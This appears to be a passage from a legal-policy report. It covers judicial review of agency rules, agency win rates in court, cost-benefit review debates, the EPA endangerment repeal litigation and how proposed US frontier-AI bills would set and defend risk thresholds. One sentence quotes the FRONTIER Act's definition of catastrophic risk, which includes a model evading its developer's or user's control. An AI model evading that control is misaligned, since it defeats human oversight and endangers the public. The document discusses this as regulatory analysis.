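The Court restated the rule in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may let a company sell a new tobacco product only if the sale is "appropriate for the protection of the public health." In 2021 it rejected more than a million applications for flavored e-cigarettes. Two companies that made flavored liquids argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. They said that in its earlier guidance the FDA had not required particular kinds of long-term study and had called applicants' plans for keeping the products away from minors "critical." The FDA then faulted the companies' evidence and, "for the sake of efficiency," did not read their plans.

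The Fifth Circuit sided with the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously vacated its judgment. Justice Samuel Alito asked whether the FDA had changed its policy and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons for it. He found no real change on scientific evidence, because the guidance had always called for rigorous evidence, though it had not specified one kind of study. The companies also argued that the FDA had promised to concentrate on devices with cartridges, which theirs did not use. Alito found no such promise, and added that the FDA had good reasons for any change because teenagers had moved from flavored cartridges to flavored disposable devices. The companies also could not claim that they had relied on lenient enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Alito's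 statement that a belief about how an agency will enforce the law is not a "serious reliance interest."

An agency can use this decision when it first sets a threshold by stating which evidence would lead it to raise or lower the number. A later revision may then look like an application of the original policy. The agency should also be careful about what it promises. The FDA did not dispute that it had called the marketing plans critical and then ignored them, and that part of the case went back to the Fifth Circuit.

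### The endangerment finding

A much larger reversal is now before the D.C. Circuit. In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles contribute to air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. That finding was the basis for its limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions. On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed the finding and all of those limits (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). EPA claims that the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion (*Oil & Gas Journal*, *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules*, 2026).

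When EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorize vehicle standards aimed at global climate change. It also questioned the science behind the 2009 finding, using a draft report by five researchers known as the Climate Working Group. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a motion by many of the challengers. They say that EPA claimed in the final rule not to rely on the report, and that it supported a different argument, that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile," with a new analysis whose data and methods the public had never seen. Menton considers this objection trivial.

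The final rule may therefore be a weaker test of *Fox* than the proposal would have been. If the judges accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, they may not need to consider its other reasons. If they reject that reading, EPA will have to defend its claim of futility, which depends on predictions about emissions and climate. Where those predictions contradict its 2009 findings, *Fox* requires a detailed explanation.

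If EPA revealed neither its data nor its method, as the challengers say, their complaint about the new analysis is more serious than the manufacturers' complaint about the revised cost estimate for blinds. But the Clean Air Act makes such objections harder to bring, because a challenger who could not have raised an objection during the comment period must first ask EPA to reconsider. This helps explain why petitioners filed four requests for reconsideration and asked the court to wait for EPA's answers. In June, Chemnick reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) that environmental and health groups were also attacking the repeal's procedures.

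On October 5, 2026, the court denied the request to put the case on hold, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It also denied a group of young people's request to suspend the repeal, which they argued violates their constitutional and religious rights. It left a dispute about the record to the judges who will decide the case. Some challengers say that EPA revised its responses to comments after announcing the repeal, and they want the earlier version in the record. That version could show whether EPA had finished answering the comments when it made its decision. The court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs. In late November the docket showed no ruling on whether the repeal is lawful.

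### What happens when an agency loses

The APA requires judges to take "due account" of prejudicial error, so an agency can still win if its mistake was harmless. How much this helps the agency depends on the statute and the kind of mistake. In the window blind case, the manufacturers only had to show that they had something useful to say about the missing data. Under the Clean Air Act, a procedural error counts only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that EPA would otherwise have changed the rule significantly. Barrett thought this provision alone would probably save the ozone plan, but the majority declined to consider it because EPA's lawyers had not raised it.

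Harmless error is hard to reconcile with *Chenery*. If judges uphold a decision because the agency would have reached the same result anyway, they are partly guessing at reasons the agency never gave. In the e-cigarette case, the FDA argued that reading the marketing plans would have changed nothing, because it had read very similar plans from other companies and rejected their products. The Fifth Circuit thought an error was harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court called that too strict, since a court may also uphold a decision that depends on many findings, only one of which is wrong, when sending it back would be pointless. But the Court also suggested that the FDA's reading of the law might be too generous to agencies, and left the question to the Fifth Circuit.

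If the error matters, the court must either vacate the agency's decision or remand it without vacating. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit usually considers how serious the flaw is, including whether the agency could probably justify the same decision, and how much disruption vacatur would cause. A missing explanation is easier to repair than a missing risk estimate. A few judges doubt that the APA allows courts to vacate rules at all, though courts still do it regularly. The Supreme Court encouraged restraint in *Seven County*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that, according to the Court, a gap in an environmental statement would not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval of the railroad in that case.

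The choice between vacatur and remand alone can matter more than the ruling on the agency's reasoning. Vacatur removes a protection that may be justified, while remand alone leaves companies paying for a rule that the agency may never successfully defend. In the window blind case, Pan vacated the rule without discussing the effect on children's safety. The Consumer Federation of America, which had supported the rule in court, notes that a two-year-old died in a window covering accident in July 2023, while the case was pending. The rule might not have prevented that death, because it would have applied only to new blinds. Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) points out that the Commission could fix the problems and issue a replacement.

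Agencies have taken anywhere from a few months to several decades to replace what they lost:

| What the agency lost | What it did next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Truckers' hours (2007) | Kept the same limits, with a new explanation | 5 months |
| Finding on power plants in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) | Made the finding again after considering cost | 10 months |
| Repeal of the seatbelt standard (1983) | Restored the standard with a phase-in | About 1 year |
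| Decision on storing nuclear waste (2012) | Wrote a full environmental statement and a new rule | About 2 years |
| Radiation standard for Yucca Mountain (2004) | Extended it to a million years | 4 years |
| Workplace limit for benzene (1980) | Adopted the same limit after estimating the risk | 7 years |
| Asbestos ban (1991) | Banned the one type of asbestos still in use | 32 years |
| Foam insulation ban (1983) | Did not replace it | – |

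After losing in court, the agencies that replaced their rules fastest were mostly those that could keep their decision and explain it better. By contrast, the Labor Department took seven years to produce the risk finding missing from its benzene rule, and EPA waited to replace its asbestos rule until Congress had changed the law.

An agency under a new president may not want to defend the old rule, and it can ask the court to pause the case while it writes a replacement. In a dispute over drinking water limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, EPA (2026) argued that the D.C. Circuit has granted such requests even after oral argument.

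## How often agencies lose, and how closely judges should look

Lawyers remember *Business Roundtable* and the asbestos case partly because the agencies lost, so these cases don't show how agencies usually fare in court. Several scholars have counted wins and losses across larger sets of cases. Their figures can help a regulator estimate its chances, and they are also evidence in a long debate about how closely judges should examine an agency's reasons.

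### Win rates

In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) counted 64 Supreme Court decisions, beginning with the 1982–83 term, on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost five of these cases solely for acting arbitrarily and three more for both acting arbitrarily and violating their statutes. Gersen and Vermeule therefore consider *State Farm* an exception and the deferential opinion in *Baltimore Gas* more representative of what the Court does.

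Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined 653 appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. About 85% of these concerned the labor board, which makes policy mainly by deciding individual disputes, so the agencies' overall win rate is weak evidence of how often courts uphold rules. David Zaring combined existing studies with new data and found that agencies won about equally often whichever standard of review the court applied. Davis Noll's *Tired of Winning* compared the first Trump administration's record in court with those of earlier administrations.

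| Decisions counted | Share that agencies won |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court, arbitrariness alone | 92% |
| Appeals courts, EPA and the labor board together | 64% |
| Appeals courts, EPA only | Nearly 80% |
| Zaring's combined data, all standards of review | About 70% |
| Administrations before the first Trump administration | About 70% |
| First Trump administration | 23% |

None of these figures gives the odds that a particular rule will survive. Most major rules never reach a court, and opponents choose which ones to fight. Agencies also adapt to how strict judges are, so they may write more careful rules under stricter judges and win as often as before, or take more risks under lenient ones and lose more. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, can filter the cases there further by declining to appeal weak ones.

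Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge this problem but doubt that it matters much, because agencies' win rate hardly varies with the standard of review. This is weak evidence, since the win rate would also stay steady if agencies adjusted their work to whatever judges demanded. The first Trump administration may show what happens when agencies don't adjust. Davis Noll attributes its losses to agencies repeatedly exceeding their statutory authority and skipping required procedures, and argues that judges' ideology does not explain the low win rate.

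### Results since *Loper Bright*

If the standard of review makes little difference, the end of *Chevron* deference should not have changed much. *Deference Realities* (2026) tests whether the standard matters, using language models to classify who won in about 500,000 published federal decisions since 1875. Agencies did not consistently do better in periods when the law told judges to defer more, including the period after *Chevron*. The article suggests that judges don't have time to redo an agency's work in most cases, so they tend to defer whatever the law says, and that in the few cases they care about, the law is flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. A limit on the most capable AI models would probably be one of those few, so an average over routine cases is a poor guide to how it would fare.

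*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* found that agencies won 57% of 91 decisions in which *Loper Bright* played a substantive part, covering roughly the first 14 months after the ruling. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) puts the rate under *Chevron* at about 70% and welcomes the drop as the ruling's intended effect. Government lawyers see less change. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* called win rates "pretty consistent." *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports the department's view that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

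A drop from 70% to 57% is more than chance alone would usually produce in 91 cases, but the two figures may cover different kinds of disputes. The 57% figure also has little bearing on risk estimates because, as *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) points out, courts still apply hard-look review to an agency's policy reasons.

### When judges examine the economics

Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a substantial but incomplete set of 38 appeals court decisions involving disputes over economic analysis. In some, the parties disagreed about whether the statute required or prohibited a cost-benefit analysis. In others, a challenger attacked the analysis for its omissions, its assumptions or its lack of public disclosure. In still others, the agency had not relied on its analysis, but judges used it as evidence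 for or against the rule because it was in the record. Cecot and Viscusi thought judges had generally pushed agencies toward more complete and open analysis, but found that some judges were much stricter than others.

Bull and Ellig (2018), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, read 33 appeals court opinions from the previous 30 years and traced part of this inconsistency to the wording of statutes. Judges looked closely when a statute listed specific costs and benefits or told the agency to choose a particular kind of option, such as the least restrictive. When a statute told the agency only to "consider" costs or adopt a "feasible" rule, some judges were just as demanding, while others deferred almost completely. The asbestos case fits this pattern, since the law required the "least burdensome" adequate measure. But wording can't explain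 everything, since the SEC and the CFTC had similarly worded duties and got opposite results from the same court.

Bull and Ellig also asked whether judicial review goes along with better analysis. They used trained readers' scores for the analyses behind 130 major rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Agencies studied costs and benefits more thoroughly when the statute was specific about them, and also when an appeals court had already examined their analysis of a similar rule. Agencies may have learned from being sued, or the rules that attract lawsuits may be ones they would have studied carefully anyway.

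Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, used scores from the same project to test whether good analysis helps a rule survive. Of 126 rules that agencies completed, courts struck down at least part of 23, or 18%. The scores ran from 0 to 20, with an average of 10.7. The result depended on whether the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decision:

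- For the 53 rules with such an explanation, each additional point went with a drop of 3.7 percentage points in the chance of losing.
- For the other 73, the quality of the analysis made no detectable difference.
- Explaining the role of a very poor analysis, one that scored 5 or less, went with a higher chance of losing.

This suggests that an agency should do the analysis well and explain how it used the analysis. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The statistical model uses 25 variables to account for 23 losses, so any single result is fragile, although Carrigan and colleagues got similar results with far fewer variables. They also included losses that had nothing to do with economics and counted unchallenged rules as having survived.

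Good analysis probably doesn't prevent lawsuits. Carrigan and colleagues describe earlier interviews with 25 senior economists and other officials at federal agencies. Most said the risk of being sued depends on how costly and controversial a rule is.

### The argument for strict review

Masur and Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, want courts to strike down rules that lack an adequate cost-benefit analysis. They defend both *Business Roundtable* and the asbestos decision, which most scholars have condemned.

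They accept that agency officials know more than judges about the subject of a rule. But officials may be biased by ideology, by public pressure to do something, or by loyalty to a president who can fire them. Such bias is hard to detect when an agency explains its rule in words rather than numbers. An agency can always say that pollution is harmful and that less of it would be better, which would justify any pollution rule. Numbers allow a generalist to check a specialist. The head of a drug company who knows little chemistry can still ask for a forecast of a new drug's sales and legal risks and see whether it makes sense.

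Masur and Posner say that much of this checking takes no special expertise. A judge can see whether the agency estimated the costs and benefits, converted them into dollars and discounted both in the same way. Judges can also spot some substantive errors, such as ignoring the dangers of a substitute product or failing to discuss relevant published studies. When studies conflict, Masur and Posner would sometimes let the agency decide which to believe.

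They would apply the same test to deregulation. To repeal a rule whose benefits exceed its costs, an agency would have to show that the repeal does more good than harm, which it usually could not do. They therefore reject the common complaint that cost-benefit analysis favors conservatives.

They are strictest about rules with uncertain benefits, and think an agency should usually not issue a rule if it cannot tell whether the rule would do more good than harm. They make an exception for close cases in which the agency's staff have good reasons that are hard to put into words. The agency may then issue the rule, but it must publish a numerical estimate and explain why it could not derive one from data. Others can later compare the estimate with what happened.

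### The argument for thin review

Gersen and Vermeule think judges should ask only whether the agency acted for a reason, and they accept reasons that come from limited time, money and information. An agency might sensibly choose a workable policy without comparing it to every alternative, because the comparison would take years. Its experts may also know things from experience that are hard to explain to a three-judge panel. On cost-benefit analysis, they agree that a sensible person weighs advantages and disadvantages, but they deny that this requires putting everything into numbers, a method that many economists and philosophers reject.

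Part of their argument has lost its legal basis since 2016. They wrote that a statute determines which factors an agency must consider, and that when the statute was unclear, *Chevron* let the agency decide. Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide that question. Bolinder now wants courts to be stricter about an agency's legal authority, but agrees that they should review its discretionary decisions less strictly.

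*Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (Vermeule 2017) extends the argument to cases in which nobody can attach a probability to the possible outcomes. One of its examples is the flat-tailed horned lizard, which the Secretary of the Interior had to consider listing as a threatened species. Scientists had discredited the old method of estimating the lizard population by counting droppings, and a newer method of catching and marking the lizards had not yet given reliable results. The secretary found that the lizards survived throughout their current range. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit rejected this finding because a lack of evidence that the lizards were declining is not evidence that they were surviving.

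Vermeule answers that the opposite finding would have been just as unfounded. The secretary had a good reason to choose, because the law required a decision, but no good reason to prefer either answer. Vermeule thinks a court should accept such a choice, and that even flipping a coin can sometimes be rational. He suggests that judges can recognize the situation by signs such as an objection that would defeat whichever option the agency picked, or a disagreement that qualified experts cannot settle. A judge can also ask the agency to state openly that it has run out of reasons.

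The secretary in the lizard case would have failed that last test, because he claimed to know that the lizards were surviving. The Ninth Circuit could have faulted him for that claim and still let him decline to list the species, as long as he admitted that nobody knew.

An agency faces a different kind of uncertainty when the danger comes from people who respond to what it does. The Department of Energy wanted to build a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at a nuclear weapons research site in Livermore, California. It used an army model designed for accidents and natural disasters to estimate the harm from a release. Opponents' experts objected that such a model does not fit terrorism. Vermeule adds that terrorists could read the department's analysis. They might take a low estimate to mean that security was lax, or that an attack would achieve little, and nobody could know which. The Ninth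 Circuit upheld the department in 2012, mainly because an agency may rely on its own experts when experts disagree. People who might misuse an AI model could react to a regulator's published estimates in the same way.

Vermeule leaves judges one important task, checking that the agency made a reasonable effort to gather information before it declared the question unanswerable. But he would have them defer to the agency when nobody can tell whether more research would be worth its cost.

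### Positions in between

Sunstein's view combines parts of both. He wrote, in a passage that Gersen and Vermeule quote, that when the evidence permits an agency to quantify an effect, "it would be arbitrary not to quantify." He also thought that adopting a rule whose costs exceed its benefits would generally be arbitrary, unless a statute requires it. The passage comes from an article he wrote with Vermeule, who rejected its argument so firmly that Sunstein had to put it in a separate section under his own name.

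Sunstein is more lenient about the quality of the agency's work. Writing about limits on arsenic, he argued that agencies must sometimes decide while the science is uncertain and rely on disputed values. He would have judges leave a decision alone if the agency has been "both open and reasonable," but not if the decision is indefensible. Masur and Posner note that his list of errors that justify overturning a rule is shorter than theirs.

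Catherine Sharkey has proposed another compromise, in which judges would review a decision less intensively if a high-quality cost-benefit analysis supported it. Gersen and Vermeule criticize this proposal. Carrigan and colleagues' results suggest that judges may already do something like this when an agency explains how it used its analysis.

### What the evidence says about the disagreement

The dispute is partly about whether judges are competent to check numbers, and their record is mixed. Judge Pan caught the agency's arithmetic errors in the window blind case, but the Fifth Circuit probably overstated how much 20 rats mattered to the risk estimate for foam insulation. These cases support Masur and Posner's view that judges can check arithmetic and consistency, but also their critics' doubts about judges reviewing scientific models. *US Courts on Agency Valuation of Environmental Benefits*,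 the abstract of a talk, adds that an agency must decide which benefits count before it can measure them. That choice depends partly on values and the statute's purpose, so the agency's technical expertise is a weaker reason to defer to it.

The evidence on agencies' incentives favors some form of review. Bull and Ellig found better analysis where there had been earlier court review. Carrigan and colleagues also cite a study of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which stopped analyzing costs and benefits after Congress relaxed the requirement to do so. The commission believed that skipping the analysis would speed up its rules.

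The Commission's belief points to the main objection to strict review, which is that it slows agencies down or discourages them from making rules at all. Scholars call this ossification, and Thomas McGarity made the argument well known in 1992. Gersen and Vermeule think ossification is largely a myth, and that arbitrariness review can scare agencies but rarely hurts them. They cite research in which EPA rules took a year and a half on average, and a broader survey that found agencies issue many rules fairly quickly.

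Those studies cover only the rules that agencies made, not the ones they abandoned or never began. Even an exaggerated fear of judicial review does harm if it deters a regulator from attempting a difficult rule. Most of OSHA's workplace limits still date from around 1971, because the court vacated its attempt to replace them all at once. The evidence suggests that judicial review has not greatly reduced the number of rules, but that it can stop rules that depend on difficult science and could impose large costs. Cecot and Viscusi sensibly conclude that any increase in judicial oversight should itself pass a cost-benefit test, which would include the harm from delaying good rules.

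Delay matters more because courts rarely make an agency act. Gersen and Vermeule explain that courts presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. They can review a refusal to make a rule, but that review is "extremely limited." The Supreme Court has occasionally intervened, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after EPA declined to decide whether greenhouse gases counted as pollution.

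Once an agency makes a rule, judges seem about as willing to find it too weak as too strict. Bull and Ellig studied major appeals court cases about economic analysis and found that courts rejected the challenge in 57% of them, according to a summary by Carrigan and colleagues. Where the agency lost, 44% of the decisions suggested that it had regulated too much and 56% too little. These figures leave out dangers that no agency has addressed, and an agency afraid of losing in court can nearly always avoid that risk by doing nothing.

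### Rare and very large harms

Both sides expect experience to expose a bad regulator. Masur and Posner want agencies to publish their estimates so that people can check them later. Gersen and Vermeule, in a passage that Masur and Posner quote with approval, expect judges to grow skeptical over time of an agency that keeps citing knowledge it cannot explain. Neither safeguard works well for a rare catastrophe. Suppose an agency estimates the chance of one at 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 98% if that estimate is right and 99.98% if the true figure is 1 in 100,000. Those 20 years would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the agency had exaggerated the danger a hundredfold.

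Masur and Posner's advice not to regulate on thin evidence is also riskier for catastrophes than for ordinary hazards. An agency can usually wait for better data on an ordinary hazard and correct its mistake after moderate harm, but the missing data on a catastrophe might come only from the catastrophe itself. Their procedural checks are still useful, because a judge who has no idea how likely a disaster is can see whether the agency used the same probability throughout, discounted costs and benefits in the same way, and considered what its rule might make worse.

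Vermeule's argument is strongest on the probability itself. He objects to *New York v. NRC*, the 2012 nuclear waste case, because the D.C. Circuit seemed to require probabilities for events in the very distant future, and he believes nobody can justify such numbers. He also argues that an agency may assume the worst case, the best case, or anything in between.

Decision theorists express this choice as a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

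value of a safeguard = α × (benefit in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (benefit in the best case)

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion. In the worst case it prevents $1 trillion of harm, and in the best case there is no danger and it prevents nothing. The safeguard is worth its cost if the weight given to the worst case, α, is more than 1%. An agency that used a weight of 2% would require the safeguard, and one that used 0.5% would not. No data can show which agency is right, because the weight reflects an attitude to danger, not an estimate of how likely the danger is.

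Under Vermeule's approach, a court would uphold either agency's decision. That would protect a cautious regulator from companies that demand proof of a probability, but it would also protect a successor who chose a lower weight and repealed the safeguard. A successor who accepted all the old findings but was less worried would not owe the more detailed explanation that *Fox* requires, unless someone had seriously relied on the old rule. A regulator that wants its threshold to last therefore has a reason to base as much of it as possible on findings of fact, which are harder for a later administration to set aside than a preference for caution.

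## What an AI regulator in the United States would have to find

No federal law limits how much catastrophic risk an AI model may pose. Members of Congress have proposed a regulator, but their bills differ on what it would have to find before it could act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals as of early December, all of which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a fourth.

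Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. According to Policy Gradients, it came out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19. The July bill overrides some state laws, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, which still relies on private organizations to assess models and lets the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

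### Severity without a probability

The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- help with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
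- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define how severe the incident must be, but only the words "foreseeable" and "material" to define how likely it must be. A 1 in 100 chance of such an incident is surely material, but a developer and a regulator could argue for years about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is. The bill does not expressly direct the regulator to define "material," so after *Loper Bright* a judge would first have to decide how much discretion the agency has to define it.

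Another definition comes closer to a standard of acceptable risk. A model has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its safeguards ensure that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Under this cost-benefit test, a more useful model is allowed more risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, but a model with the same risk and only $5 billion in annual benefits fails.

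The test also doesn't require another safeguard once the benefits outweigh the risk, even if the safeguard would cost less than the losses it would prevent. If the first developer could halve its risk for $1 billion a year, it would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the definition wouldn't require it to do so. The bill also doesn't state whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to discount them. Choices like these determined whether EPA's power plant rule looked worthwhile in *Michigan v. EPA*.

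### What the regulator would decide by rule

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules through notice and comment, with three sets due within 180 days of the law's enactment. The first would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, the second would govern the licensing of private verifiers, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are significant. Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verifier.

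None of these rules clearly includes a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each framework must cover how the developer identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer," which suggests that developers choose their own. A regulator that wanted a single industry-wide limit could argue that it was a "minimum requirement" for frameworks. Developers would probably have the better argument, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow," though courts give a sponsor's summary little weight. If Congress wants a regulator to set a limit, it should say so in the statute.

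The Under Secretary would compare benefits and risks mainly in decisions about verifiers. Before licensing a verifier, she must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. She must revoke the license if models the verifier approved do not reach that level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. To revoke a license on this ground, she would have to find that a particular model's benefits did not outweigh its risks, and a court could review that finding. The APA covers federal agencies, so a developer could not use it to challenge the private verifier's own assessment.

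The 180-day deadline leaves little time to build a record. EPA rules have taken about a year and a half on average, and in the chloroform case a deadline set by Congress did not excuse EPA from using the best available science. The July bill could also cause trouble by exempting verifiers' assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act without addressing whether the Under Secretary may base a rule on reports that commenters cannot see. The window blind rule was struck down partly because the agency had withheld reports.

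### Stopping a model in an emergency

The July bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." He must consult the Under Secretary but does not need her agreement. If she disagreed in writing, her objections would probably be in the record, and the Secretary would have a harder time persuading judges to defer to his department's expertise.

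The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. He must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. To issue a final order, he needs a written finding that gives the facts and his main reasons. The bill's deadlines would leave him little time if the developer asked for a hearing on the last possible day:

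| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. If he took all the time allowed for the hearing, he would have five days left to issue the final order. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

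At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The burden effectively shifts to the developer in the federal district court in Washington, where the judge reviews a final order under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it. No court may review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. A model could therefore be off the market for six weeks before any judge considered the evidence.

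The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" could cause disputes. Read literally, it covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away, which would let the Secretary act against almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers would argue that "imminent" must narrow that power. It would be safer for the Secretary to explain why the harm could occur before an ordinary rule or negotiation could prevent it.

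The Secretary must include a technical assessment only if the department has published testing methods that bear on the finding, and the assessment must apply those methods. This gives the department a reason not to publish its methods, although publishing them would help it in court. A Secretary who followed a method announced in advance could show that he had treated the developer like any other, and the judge could see how the test results led to the finding.

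### Who decides and who has to prove it

The other proposals would require different records, even for the same model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including inside the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger."

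Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft in October 2026. Under that draft, the government could block an AI model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | How the government stops a model | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary issues an order | The Secretary, at a hearing in his own department |
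| MONITOR Act | The regulator withholds approval | Mostly the developer, as in other licensing systems |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model fails government standards, or the Secretary blocks it | The government for the standards, then mostly the developer |
| Anthropic's draft | A court blocks it | The government |

Suppose tests show that a model can guide a beginner through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus, and experts disagree about whether it could help with the rest. A licensing agency could refuse approval because the developer had not shown that the model was safe, much as the FDA turned down flavored e-cigarettes. The agency would still need to apply its announced criteria and respond to the developer's evidence, but gaps in the science would count against the applicant.

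Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make a finding of danger himself. If he explained why he believed the more worried experts, a judge would probably defer to him, as the D.C. Circuit deferred to EPA's choice of a cancer model in *Huntsman*. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would hear from both sides' experts and decide whom to believe. The government would get much less deference, and in an ordinary civil case it would need to persuade the judge that its account was more likely true than not. It would have to prove that the risk existed and was imminent, but not that a catastrophe was more likely than not. However, *Chenery* would not limit the government to the reasons an official had written down earlier, so it could bring new evidence to court.

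The burden also affects what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing law, an unapproved model would stay off the market, so delay would harm the developer and its customers. Under the other approaches, a developer could usually release a model if the government had not gathered enough evidence in time.

The SAFE draft would place the heaviest rulemaking burden on a regulator. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Someone would sue over such a limit, and CAISI would have to explain why it had not chosen a slightly faster pace. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after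 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly, but it would give the agency three times as long to prepare as the FRONTIER Act's 180 days.

### The computing-power threshold

The July FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning. The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for danger because computing power is easier to measure.

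Nobody could challenge that number as arbitrary under the APA, because Congress would have set it and the APA's definition of an agency excludes Congress. A company could still argue that the law was unconstitutional, but an ordinary economic law needs only a conceivable rational basis. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation" without evidence. Judges would ask for more if they decided that the law restricted speech, as developers who publish their models might claim. Otherwise, Congress could pick 10^26 because it was a round number, while an agency that did so would lose, as EPA did when it based limits for sewage sludge on what plants were already producing.

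Likewise, if Congress wrote a limit on the risk itself into a statute, such as "one chance in a million per year," the regulator would not have to defend that limit, but it would have to defend its finding that a particular model exceeded it.

However, a number in a statute is hard to correct. The July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by rule but not lower it. She must review it at least every two years and set it at the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. These instructions conflict with the ban on lowering the threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. The Under Secretary could find such models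 dangerous but be unable to lower the threshold to cover them.

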